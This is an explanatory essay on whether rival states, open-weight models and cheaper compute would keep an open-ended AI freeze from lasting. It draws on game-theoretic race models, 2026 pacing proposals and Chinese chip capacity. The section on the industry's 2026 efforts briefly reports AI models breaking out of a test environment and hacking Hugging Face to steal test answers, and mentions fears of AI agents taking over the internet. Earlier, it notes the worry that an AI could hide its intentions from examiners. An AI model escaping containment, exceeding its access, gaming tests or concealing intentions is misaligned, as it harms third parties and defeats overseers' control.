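# Whether Rival States and Open-Weight AI Models Would Keep an AI Freeze from Lasting

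## What an AI freeze is and why its permanence is disputed

An AI freeze is a legal halt, with no fixed end date, to building AI systems more capable than today's. People could keep using existing systems. Campaigners, scientists and legislators have proposed freezes of this kind since 2023. Most of them fear that AI will become superintelligent, meaning that it exceeds human abilities across the board, and escape human control. One objection is that a halt with no end date might never end, and humanity would then forgo the medicine and wealth that more advanced AI could bring. Accelerationists want faster AI development, and those relevant here want it mainly because they fear this kind of stagnation.

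A common answer to the fear of a permanent freeze is that it could not last, because China and other states outside it would keep developing AI, nobody can recall a model that its makers have already released, and each level of ability gets cheaper to reach. How reassuring these reasons are depends on who has frozen what, and on what "permanent" means.

### Freeze, pause, pacing and licence

Proposals for an AI freeze differ in how long it would last. The 2023 open letter that made the idea famous asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. A later statement, signed by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for a prohibition on superintelligence "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" on its safety and strong public support. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act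 Section by Section* (2026), a guide to a bill in the US Senate, quotes both. The prohibition would have no fixed end, because scientific consensus might never be reached.

Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that chip export restrictions, taxes on data centers and laws against layoffs would all probably slow AI somewhat, whether or not governments intended them to.

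Licensing is harder to classify. A licensing regime lets developers build and release stronger systems once they meet a safety standard. Bostrom thinks this might be better in theory than an outright ban, though legislators could struggle to write sensible criteria with enough precision. If no developer can meet the standard, the licensing regime is in effect a freeze.

### Three meanings of "permanent"

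In the strict sense, a permanent freeze is one that nobody ever lifts. The researcher Matthew Barnett briefly considers such a freeze in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). He suggests that over centuries, people living under a sufficiently stable world regime might come to see technological standstill as natural and desirable, though he does not find this particularly plausible.

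A freeze is permanent in the legal sense if it has no expiry date. Every freeze meets that test by definition, so the label is little guide to how long one will last; a new majority could repeal it after two years. Drafters often use a condition instead of a date. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that lasts until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risk. Someone then has to show that the condition has been met and convince others that it has.

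The remaining sense is a delay of decades. Such a freeze does end, but too late for many people now alive. Bostrom gives the arithmetic behind this worry. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. If superintelligence arrives and goes well, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that it kills everyone at once instead. Launching now then gives a longer expected life than never launching whenever

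(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. The result leans heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the same calculation would give a threshold of about 33%. It also counts only people who already exist, and leaves out the future generations on whose behalf much of the case for caution rests.

Even so, when Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time, his model usually favors a delay of a single-digit number of years, and a longer one only if the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow. On these assumptions, a pause of a few years is often worthwhile, but a forty-year freeze seldom is. Someone can therefore consistently support a short pause and dread a long freeze, and most of the argument is about whether the pause would turn into the freeze.

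### How a freeze could come about, and why it might fail

Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance of a long freeze, in which society would impose legal restrictions that prevent advanced AI from spreading for more than ten years after the date it would have spread without regulation. To count, the restrictions would also have to lack a fixed, predictable expiry date, though they need not last forever. By advanced AI he meant systems that can automate nearly all human intellectual labor at a running cost below $25 per subjective hour.

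The range is wide and Barnett does not derive it from a model, so the number deserves little weight. The wording of the criteria matters more. The restrictions have to work for ten years, so a law that forbids advanced AI while the technology spreads anyway would not count towards the estimate.

Barnett describes three routes to an indefinite halt. Governments might write one into law because they fear AI in general, as people now fear human cloning. They might order a temporary halt and then extend it. Germany did this with nuclear energy after the Fukushima accident of 2011, when a three-month moratorium became a phase-out of all its nuclear plants. Or regulators might tighten their rules until they amount to a ban. Barnett's example is nuclear energy in the United States, where building a plant is nominally legal but capacity has been essentially flat since 1990.

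Barnett expects governments to extend a temporary halt by default, for reasons particular to AI. He knows of no way for a developer to strictly prove a new system safe, since the main worry is an AI that hides its intentions even under close examination. If the law required such proof, he doubts anyone could supply it for decades. Unused hardware and methods would also build up during a freeze, creating an overhang that allows a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the freeze ends. The longer the halt, the bigger the likely jump, and the more reason a cautious government has to extend the halt again. People with other motives, such as fear for their jobs, might also support an extension. Bostrom lists a similar outcome among the ways a pause could go wrong: a brief moratorium that "calcifies into a de facto permaban".

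The argument from proof works only against a law that requires proof. One commenter on Barnett's essay objected that research would continue during a moratorium, and that experts could clear particular kinds of AI as they came to understand them. Barnett replied that a moratorium, in the ordinary sense, means not building the technology at all until the moratorium ends. The disagreement is partly about the word "moratorium", but it is also substantive, because a halt with a working procedure for exceptions is closer to licensing and less likely to persist.

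Barnett argues that a long freeze could come about fairly easily but could not easily survive. Without strong global coordination, "and probably a world government", any nation could break the agreement, develop AI alone and become enormously rich, perhaps richer within a decade than the rest of the world combined. He compares this to the problem of tax havens. Governments have a strong common interest in keeping a minimum tax on capital and have tried several times to stamp out the havens, but they persist because a country that sets a low rate attracts capital from all the others. An agreement is stable if no party able to break it would gain by doing so. International tax cooperation is not stable in this sense, and Barnett expects an AI freeze to be even less stable because the gain from defecting is much larger.

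The comparison is imperfect because a tax haven needs little more than a statute and some banks, whereas training frontier AI takes advanced chips and a great deal of electricity, which other states may be able to withhold. Barnett would answer that this obstacle shrinks as training gets cheaper. He concludes that sustaining an indefinite pause for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, and perhaps wars against countries that refused to join. He calls this conclusion uncertain, and says one can take it either as a reason to think a long freeze is infeasible or as an indication of the harm it would involve.

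The dispute over permanence comes down to two of Barnett's claims, that governments may well impose a long freeze and that a long freeze would fail without something like a world government. The claims are compatible because they concern different lengths of time. A ten-year delay is enough to satisfy Barnett's estimate, while a police state becomes necessary only after "a few decades". Ordinary governments could sustain a freeze between those lengths by ordinary means, and it would still deprive a generation of AI's benefits. If Barnett is right on both counts, the leaks protect humanity from a permanent freeze but do much less against one that lasts twenty years.

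Another commenter thought the danger of tyranny was exaggerated, arguing that "people and states will almost certainly prefer not-pausing to totalitarianism." Barnett answered that about 26% of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies. That shows that many governments are willing to rule this way at home, but not that they would accept such rule from a world government, so the commenter seems to be right on this point. If so, a very long freeze is more likely to end in collapse than in tyranny, as people whose argument relies on the leaks have been saying.

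### Who freezes, and for how long

Barnett writes mostly of "society" imposing a pause. Bostrom distinguishes three cases by who pauses. He ranks them by how long they would last but gives no durations in years.

In the mildest case, the company that is ahead when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most human intellectual work) becomes possible could use some or all of its lead for extra precautions. A lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current level, and Bostrom puts current leads at "a small number of months". No law compels the company to stop, so this is a voluntary pause and not a freeze. It ends when a competitor catches up, unless the competitor agrees to stop too. Bostrom finds this type of pause relatively attractive, partly because it needs no enforcement apparatus and is less likely to end with superintelligence being abandoned.

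A government moratorium can last longer, presumably because a law does not lapse when a foreign rival catches up. If other countries continue development, the freeze is unilateral. Bostrom sees a greater risk here that the halt outlasts its usefulness. He thinks a moratorium that officials adopt as a practical measure is less likely to become permanent than one that grows out of a mass movement against AI, because such a movement may stigmatize the idea of superintelligence. He also worries that national security exemptions could push the work into the military.

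An internationally agreed prohibition carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent. In its strongest form, a global freeze would bind every state able to train advanced AI, and under tight enforcement "there would be no place where AI development could continue". A company that uses its lead to slow down still has competitors pressing it to resume, and a country that freezes alone has foreign rivals whose progress gives its citizens a reason to reconsider. A global freeze removes that pressure. Looser enforcement would restore it, but Bostrom warns that development would then continue only in the least cooperative states or in the secret programs of states that signed and cheated. He also mentions a more modest arrangement that would be a pause rather than a freeze, in which the United States and China would suspend large training runs for a finite period and let inspectors check that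 their biggest AI centers were idle.

### Proposals of 2026

The most prominent proposal for a government moratorium is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on September 3 and unveiled on September 23, 2026. According to Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a process for reviewing models. After that, the agency would have to approve advanced systems before their release. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill contains all three of Barnett's routes: a ban in statute, a temporary halt until the agency writes its rules, and then a licensing regime of unknown strictness.

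A ban on superintelligence is in principle narrower than a freeze because it allows systems more capable than today's, up to the banned level. How much it allows depends on the definition. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The bill would therefore ban even systems that only equal people, which leaves much less room for development than the word superintelligence suggests.

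The bill also directs the government to seek international agreements, but the domestic pause would take effect without them, and Casar acknowledged that some in the technology industry object to this (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Critics outside the industry include the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who could accept a temporary pause, even one of several years, but opposes a ban that is both permanent and unilateral (*The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, 2026). The bill currently faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

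In June 2026 Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called for an international prohibition in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. He wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and then build an agreement with other countries. Its members would use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against anyone outside the agreement who tried to develop it. Miotti concedes that better algorithms and more efficient chips could make monitoring impossible, possibly within a few years, and takes this as a reason to hurry. ControlAI also drafted a similar British bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced as a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law, as Out-Law News notes in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. On its own the bill would be a government moratorium, though it also aims to prevent superintelligence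 outside Britain.

The frontrunner case rests only on company promises. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders cites past promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if their models became too capable for their safeguards, and complains that none has taken meaningful steps to back them up.

### Two readings of the leaks

A unilateral freeze would leave everyone else free to continue developing AI, and a coalition's freeze would leave states that had not joined free to do so. Even a global freeze would leave open-weight models in circulation, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Users could improve these models by post-training, which is further training of an existing model, for example by reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good results on practice tasks). They could also use distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of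 a stronger one.

Rules on computing power lose their effect more slowly. A compute limit is a legal ceiling on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. As methods improve, algorithmic efficiency rises, which means that reaching a given level of ability takes less compute. A fixed ceiling therefore permits more capable models each year.

On one reading, a freeze can only postpone AI if the technology keeps advancing somewhere, so people who fear permanent stagnation can worry less about proposals like the Sanders bill. On another, a country that freezes alone gives up its lead without making the freeze last, and the technology arrives from states that cared less about the risks. Supporters of restraint then conclude that they need a global freeze, which Bostrom thinks is the kind most likely to become permanent. Much also depends on how quickly rival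 states or open-weight models undo a freeze. Neither a two-year delay nor a thirty-year delay is permanent, but someone who is seventy now is unlikely to live long enough to benefit after thirty years.

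## How long one country can hold back alone

A country that stops developing AI while a rival continues stays ahead only until the rival catches up. Whether stopping benefits it depends on what the rival does in the meantime and how dangerous each country believes AI is.

### Two versions of the race

Two leading AI powers, such as the United States and China, could be in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did. In an assurance game, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. A promise to hold back is easier to keep in an assurance game, because a country that trusts its rival has no reason to cheat.

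In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that people assume a prisoner's dilemma too readily. He works at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, but writes for himself. In his example, a country puts the chance of human extinction at 50% if it alone builds superintelligence and 60% if its rival builds it first. If neither rushes, the eventual risk is 10%.

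Carlsmith doesn't assign values to the outcomes, but doing so makes it easier to see where one game turns into the other. Suppose the country values survival under its own leadership at 1, survival under the rival's at 0.5, a shared world at 0.75 and extinction at 0. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first. The table gives the country's expected payoff, first using Carlsmith's odds and then if the country thinks every risk is a tenth as large.

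| What happens | Carlsmith's odds (50%, 60%, 10%) | A tenth of the risk (5%, 6%, 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Only this country races | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Both race | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Only the rival races | 0.20 | 0.47 |

With Carlsmith's odds, this is an assurance game. If the rival holds back, the country gets 0.68 by holding back too and 0.50 by racing. With a tenth of the risk, it becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing gives each country a higher score whatever the other does, but both would still prefer restraining together (0.74) to racing together (0.71). If the risk under joint restraint stays at 10%, a country that puts the risk of racing alone below about 32% will race even if its rival has stopped.

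Hostility toward a rival, like optimism about the risk, makes a country less willing to hold back. If the country values a world run by its rival at only 0.1 and a shared world at 0.55, joint restraint is worth slightly less to it than racing alone, even at a 50% risk of extinction. Carlsmith points out that a government that sees no risk at all would not want even a slowdown that bound everyone, since it would expect to lose time and gain no safety.

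In both games the best reply to a rival that races is to race, which is a strong reason not to freeze alone. Carlsmith allows one exception, when the leader's own project adds to the danger from the rival's. Suppose that the two projects fail independently and that humanity survives a race only if both go well. The chance of survival is then 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. Racing is worth 0.15 to the country and standing aside is worth 0.20, so stopping alone becomes the better choice. The assumption that both must go well may not hold, though, because if the first superintelligence settled the contest, the loser might never finish its own, and the second danger would not arise.

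Carlsmith also warns that pessimism about the other side can be self-fulfilling. In an assurance game, a government that announces its rival will obviously defect gives the rival a good reason to defect.

### What a lead buys in the formal model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known formal treatment. It models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better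 than a disaster.

When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the outcome depends on Δ, the gap between the best two. Say the leader chooses safety level x. The runner-up can draw level only by cutting its own safety to x − Δ, and since that is also its chance of success, winning this way is worth x − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth x(1 − e). The runner-up stops chasing when the two are equal, which happens at

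x = Δ/e.

A leader can take every precaution if its lead is at least as large as the enmity between rivals, e. With a lead of 0.3 and maximal enmity, it takes so few precautions that disaster follows 70% of the time. Halving the enmity while keeping the same lead reduces that to 40%.

In the model, information also makes the race more dangerous, a result that surprised its creators. With two teams, maximal enmity, and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and 67% if everyone knows every team's. A team that can see a rival close behind skimps on safety. This weakens the case for having rivals inspect each other's laboratories, although Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy could make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

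The teams in the model cannot withdraw, but the model is easy to change so that they can. Suppose two teams know nothing about capabilities, e = 0.5, and capabilities range only from 0 to 0.2, so skill counts for little and corner-cutting for a lot. Each team chooses a safety level of only 0.2 and expects a payoff of 0.15. If one team leaves, it gets 0.5, because the other no longer has a competitor and can take every precaution. If capabilities range from 0 to 1, skill counts for more, and the same two teams race in complete safety and each expects 0.75, so leaving would be a mistake. Withdrawal helps only if the race is what makes the rival careless. A government that thinks the risks are imaginary would take no more care if its competitor withdrew.

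Teams in this model choose once, and the game ends when the first team finishes. A real freeze goes on for months or years while rivals catch up.

### The length of a free pause

Suppose the leader has a lead of L months, measured at the rival's usual speed. If the leader stops and the rival continues at a fraction s of its former speed, the rival draws level after

L/s months.

A country with a six-month lead can stop for six months before losing first place if its rival does not slow down (s = 1), or for twelve months if the rival slows to half speed (s = 0.5). The leader does not fall behind during such a pause, but by the end it has no lead left. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead" and contrasts it with dropping out of the race, when a country stops even though it will fall behind.

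If a rival keeps working at the leader's old speed, a country that leads by L months can delay the technology by at most L months, whether it stops or only slows down. Suppose the leader continues at a fraction p of its old speed and the rival works at s times that old speed. The gap then closes by s − p months each month, so the lead lasts L/(s − p) months. A leader six months ahead that drops to half speed while its rival continues at full speed (s = 1) stays in front for a year. It does six months' work in that year, so the technology arrives six months later than it otherwise would, the same delay as after a full stop.

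Both numbers are hard to estimate. Bostrom's "small number of months" is a gap between AI developers, but countries also differ in computing power. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimated in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that the United States had ten times China's computing power and that this gave it a lead of one to two years. As for s, the essay *America First* suggests that pacing American laboratories would probably also slow open models made elsewhere, though it labels the idea speculation. The fraction could also exceed 1 if AI were speeding up the rival's own research, and at s = 1.5, a six-month lead would last four months.

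When the rival draws level, the leader can resume, fall behind or bargain.

Resuming is easier for a country with more hardware. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Avi Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast once the two are equally capable. At that rate, the American laboratory would gain nine-tenths of a month on its rival every month and rebuild a six-month lead in under seven months, so it could recover from losing first place.

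Parrack, however, is describing pacing, in which laboratories keep doing research below full speed and keep deploying AI. A country under a freeze could deploy only the systems it already had. The estimate would also fail if China pooled its computing power while American companies could not, or if export controls on chips broke down, both of which he discusses. He adds that no lead is reliable while rivals can steal it. A state that copies an American model's weights or imitates the model by distillation could close much of the gap overnight, with or without a pause.

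How bad it would be to fall behind depends on what AI supremacy brings. According to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, the usual case for racing rests on the premise that AI could give one superpower a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for an edge large enough to allow complete world domination. If that is true, a lead of a few months at the wrong moment could be decisive. Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks nobody has shown how a marginal advantage in frontier models becomes military domination. Factories, energy, alliances and engineers also matter. He also asks why anyone should expect the United States to stay in control of an AI powerful enough to make those other factors irrelevant. This is a good question, because if AI is powerful enough that falling behind would be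 catastrophic, leading would also be very dangerous.

Bargaining probably works best while the leading country is still ahead. A state that expects to lose the race has a strong interest in ending it, but that interest fades as it catches up. A leader that stops unconditionally gives up most of what it could have offered and can then only threaten to start again. That threat is credible only if the leader still has its laboratories, staff and chips.

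### The industry's own attempt in 2026

These calculations entered public debate in the summer of 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. On July 28 employees of the leading laboratories published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Its signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By early August the statement had 1,324 names, according to the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026).

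The statement says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. It does not yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to wanted only the option of a pause. They also acknowledged that no laboratory could realistically slow down alone, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described as a prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped with the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

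Amodei went further on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), giving two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face attack, because he thought a similar swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about dangerous agents. By 2026, he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

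Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the same access as an employee to verify its safety commitments. Companies in democracies then agree on common standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law would prevent such agreements. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

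Amodei also set an upper bound on the second step. He said democracies can safely slow down only by as much as American companies lead their authoritarian rivals, above all China. If they go further, he warned, Chinese projects will overtake them and endanger national security. Berkowitz (2026) quotes the passage in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei's bound is the L/s limit with s equal to 1, and it makes the extra year or two hard to get from the democracies alone. A six-month lead yields a year only if the rival drops to half speed, and two years only if it drops to a quarter. That may be why Amodei wants both talks with China and continued export controls on chips, since controls that slow the rival let the leader pause for longer.

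ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) summarizes the levels of agreement with China that Amodei outlined. A ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage, and compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent.

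Amodei's competitors endorsed the essay within hours. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right." *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reproduces a post in which Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and promised to admit independent evaluators too. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, thought the details needed work but called the direction correct.

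David Sacks, a former Trump official, disagreed. He promoted the argument that slowing down lets less scrupulous adversaries catch up, and he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season operation. The dare is a fair test of the companies' sincerity, but it tests the proposal poorly because a company that slows down alone uses up its lead over other American companies, and that lead may be much shorter than America's lead over China. The signatories had already explained why they wanted common rules. President Trump also opposed a slowdown, and Elliot Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump.

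On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It did not amount to a slowdown. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The laboratories have since done a little more than that. OpenAI has paused its work after safety failures and canceled a release. Parrack thinks this delayed the company by weeks to months, but OpenAI was reacting to accidents, not pacing its work by plan. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. Yet in early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly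 as a year earlier.

Amodei announced Anthropic's first concrete delays on November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) adds that the wait could grow. Michael Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) reports that the company has also put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Investors did not seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news.

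The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day wait so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He had earlier compared the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop, not just slow down. If, as he supposes, six more generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from a critical level of ability, the waits would total 84 days. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days per generation would total 12 to 18 months. That is more than a six-month lead could cover if China kept going at full speed, although the true delay would be shorter because staff could keep working with older models during each wait.

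Häggström is right that the voluntary steps are small. Six weeks is about a quarter of a six-month lead, and Anthropic is using up its own lead over OpenAI and Google, not the country's lead over China. So far nobody has come near the limit in Amodei's essay, and he does not intend to go past it. In Part 2 he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he says authoritarian states must not build it first.

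### From costly to unstable

After the initial period in which a country can pause without losing anything, a unilateral freeze causes it greater losses every month. Those losses end the freeze only if the people who bear them can change the policy or influence someone who can. People who expect a freeze to collapse usually leave out this condition. Several countries have kept expensive technology bans for decades.

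If one country froze AI development alone, AI companies would lose the most money, and they would lobby hard because they are few, rich and well organized. Defense and intelligence officials would see a rival overtake their country, and they already have influence in government. Patients might lose more than either group, but they would be unlikely to campaign because nobody can identify the cures AI would have found. The pressure to repeal the freeze would therefore come mainly from industry and the security services, and it would be strongest where they have the most influence.

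How long a freeze lasts also depends on its legal form. A president can revoke an executive order in a day. Repealing an act of Congress takes a majority in both houses and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto, so a freeze passed by Congress would be hard to repeal for the same reasons it was hard to pass. This political delay would add to L/s and could easily be longer than L/s. If the country had a six-month lead and its rival kept working at full speed, a freeze enacted just after a presidential election might leave the country behind for more than three years before voters could replace the president who signed it.

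Today's American government puts the race with China first, so it is unlikely to impose a freeze. A government that did freeze alone would probably believe that AI is extremely dangerous, or that its own program adds to the danger, as in Carlsmith's exceptional case. Such a government would be alarmed to learn that its rival had caught up, but it might respond by pressing harder for a treaty. Its successor might disagree, so the freeze would depend more on elections than on how much of its lead the country had lost.

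A rival's progress can even relieve some of the pressure to end a freeze. If people in the frozen country can buy the rival's newer systems, they get many of the benefits without repealing the freeze. Their own industry would still lose to foreign competitors and their security officials would still worry, but the public would have less to complain about. The country could then keep its freeze on building AI for a long time without stagnating. A law that also barred foreign systems would cut off these benefits and make the freeze harder to sustain.

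The argument that a freeze is unlikely to last because it puts the country at a disadvantage is therefore plausible for a great power whose security establishment treats AI as decisive, but weaker for a country that had little prospect of leading anyway. In both cases, L/s gives the date when the freezing country starts to fall behind, not the date when the freeze ends.

### Whether anyone wants to stop alone

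Supporters of a halt reply, more basically, that they never proposed to stop alone. In Alexander's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (2026), a supporter keeps explaining a plan for a mutual, verified pause with China, and an opponent keeps answering that China will win if America pauses unilaterally. The supporter finally protests that "almost nobody wants a unilateral pause."

He quotes advocates of a halt to support this. The campaign group PauseAI asks primarily for an international pause under a treaty that China must also sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a halt, writes that the goal is for enough major powers to express willingness to halt together, not for any one country to stop and fall behind. The AI researcher David Krueger wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, then the rest of the world. The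 supporter in the dialogue readily admits that China might refuse such a deal or cheat on it, and would rather debate that.

This seems a fair description of the campaigners, so much of the rhetoric about surrendering to China is aimed at a position they do not hold. Alexander also challenges critics to name somebody who does want a unilateral pause. The closest are probably Sanders and Casar, whose domestic pause would begin without waiting for other countries. Legislators can bind only their own country, so a movement that asks for a treaty may be offered a national law first.

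Krueger's sequence avoids that problem because each promise is conditional. A country that offers to stop if its rival stops loses nothing when the rival refuses. In an assurance game, such an offer may be enough if each side can see what the other is doing. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival would accept the offer and then continue in secret, unless inspectors could catch it.

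## Whether China and other outsiders would keep advancing

How soon a unilateral freeze would hurt the leading country depends on whether other countries can improve AI without its help, and whether they want to. China matters most because its models come closest to America's. It has plenty of engineers and electricity but makes too few AI chips, and its companies have used American hardware and models to fill the gap.

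### What China can make for itself

Electricity is not holding China back. Chhabra (2025) reports in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that China added more than 400 gigawatts of net generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what the United States added. China also keeps about twice the capacity it needs, while American regional grids typically hold 15% in reserve, and China produces far more science and engineering graduates. Chhabra's main claim is that China seriously lags only in chips. As Anthropic's head of national security, he had an interest in this claim because he was urging senators to tighten chip controls on his employer's Chinese competitors, but independent estimates support it.

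Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, while the American company Nvidia will sell about 5.9 million. The research group Epoch AI converts both figures into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, to allow for differences in quality. Huawei's output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, quotes a lower estimate of 1% to 2% of American output.

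Memory is the scarcest part of China's AI chips. The chips need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese factories have only begun to make it in quantity. Processors are less scarce. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an older forecast, put the advanced capacity of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, at 60,000 silicon wafers a month in 2026, a third of which would yield millions of processors for Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of the Ascend chips made this year contain foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or obtained through smuggling, and that the stockpile will run out by the end of the year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

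Better processors are out of China's reach for now. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the densest chips, and export controls keep those machines out of China. Huawei compensates by making bigger chips and wiring more of them together. In September it brought forward the training version of its next chip by nine months but admitted that supply cannot keep up (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). A week later, Somala and Bye noted the faster schedule but still expected Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030 (*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, 2026).

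If the United States stopped, the comparison with Nvidia would matter less, because China would need only enough chips to surpass the last American models. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates the computing power needed to train a model on the scale of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that some Western commentators have called frontier-class. Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it used. If it used 35 trillion tokens (word fragments), as another Chinese developer did, the main training run took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A cluster of 50,000 of Huawei's best chips, the Ascend 950DT, could do that in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 days depending on efficiency and breakdowns. The same number of Nvidia's GB300 chips would need about five days.

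The final training run may account for a fifth or less of the computing used to develop a new model, because developers first test designs and data on smaller versions. Cunningham therefore estimates that a mostly domestic program on this scale would need 50,000 to 100,000 Huawei chips for much of a year. Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 includes about 320,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips, enough for three to six such programs if nobody used the chips for anything else. Surpassing today's best American models would probably take a larger program. China could still keep advancing on its own chips, but much more slowly than the United States does now.

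### Chips that China smuggles and rents

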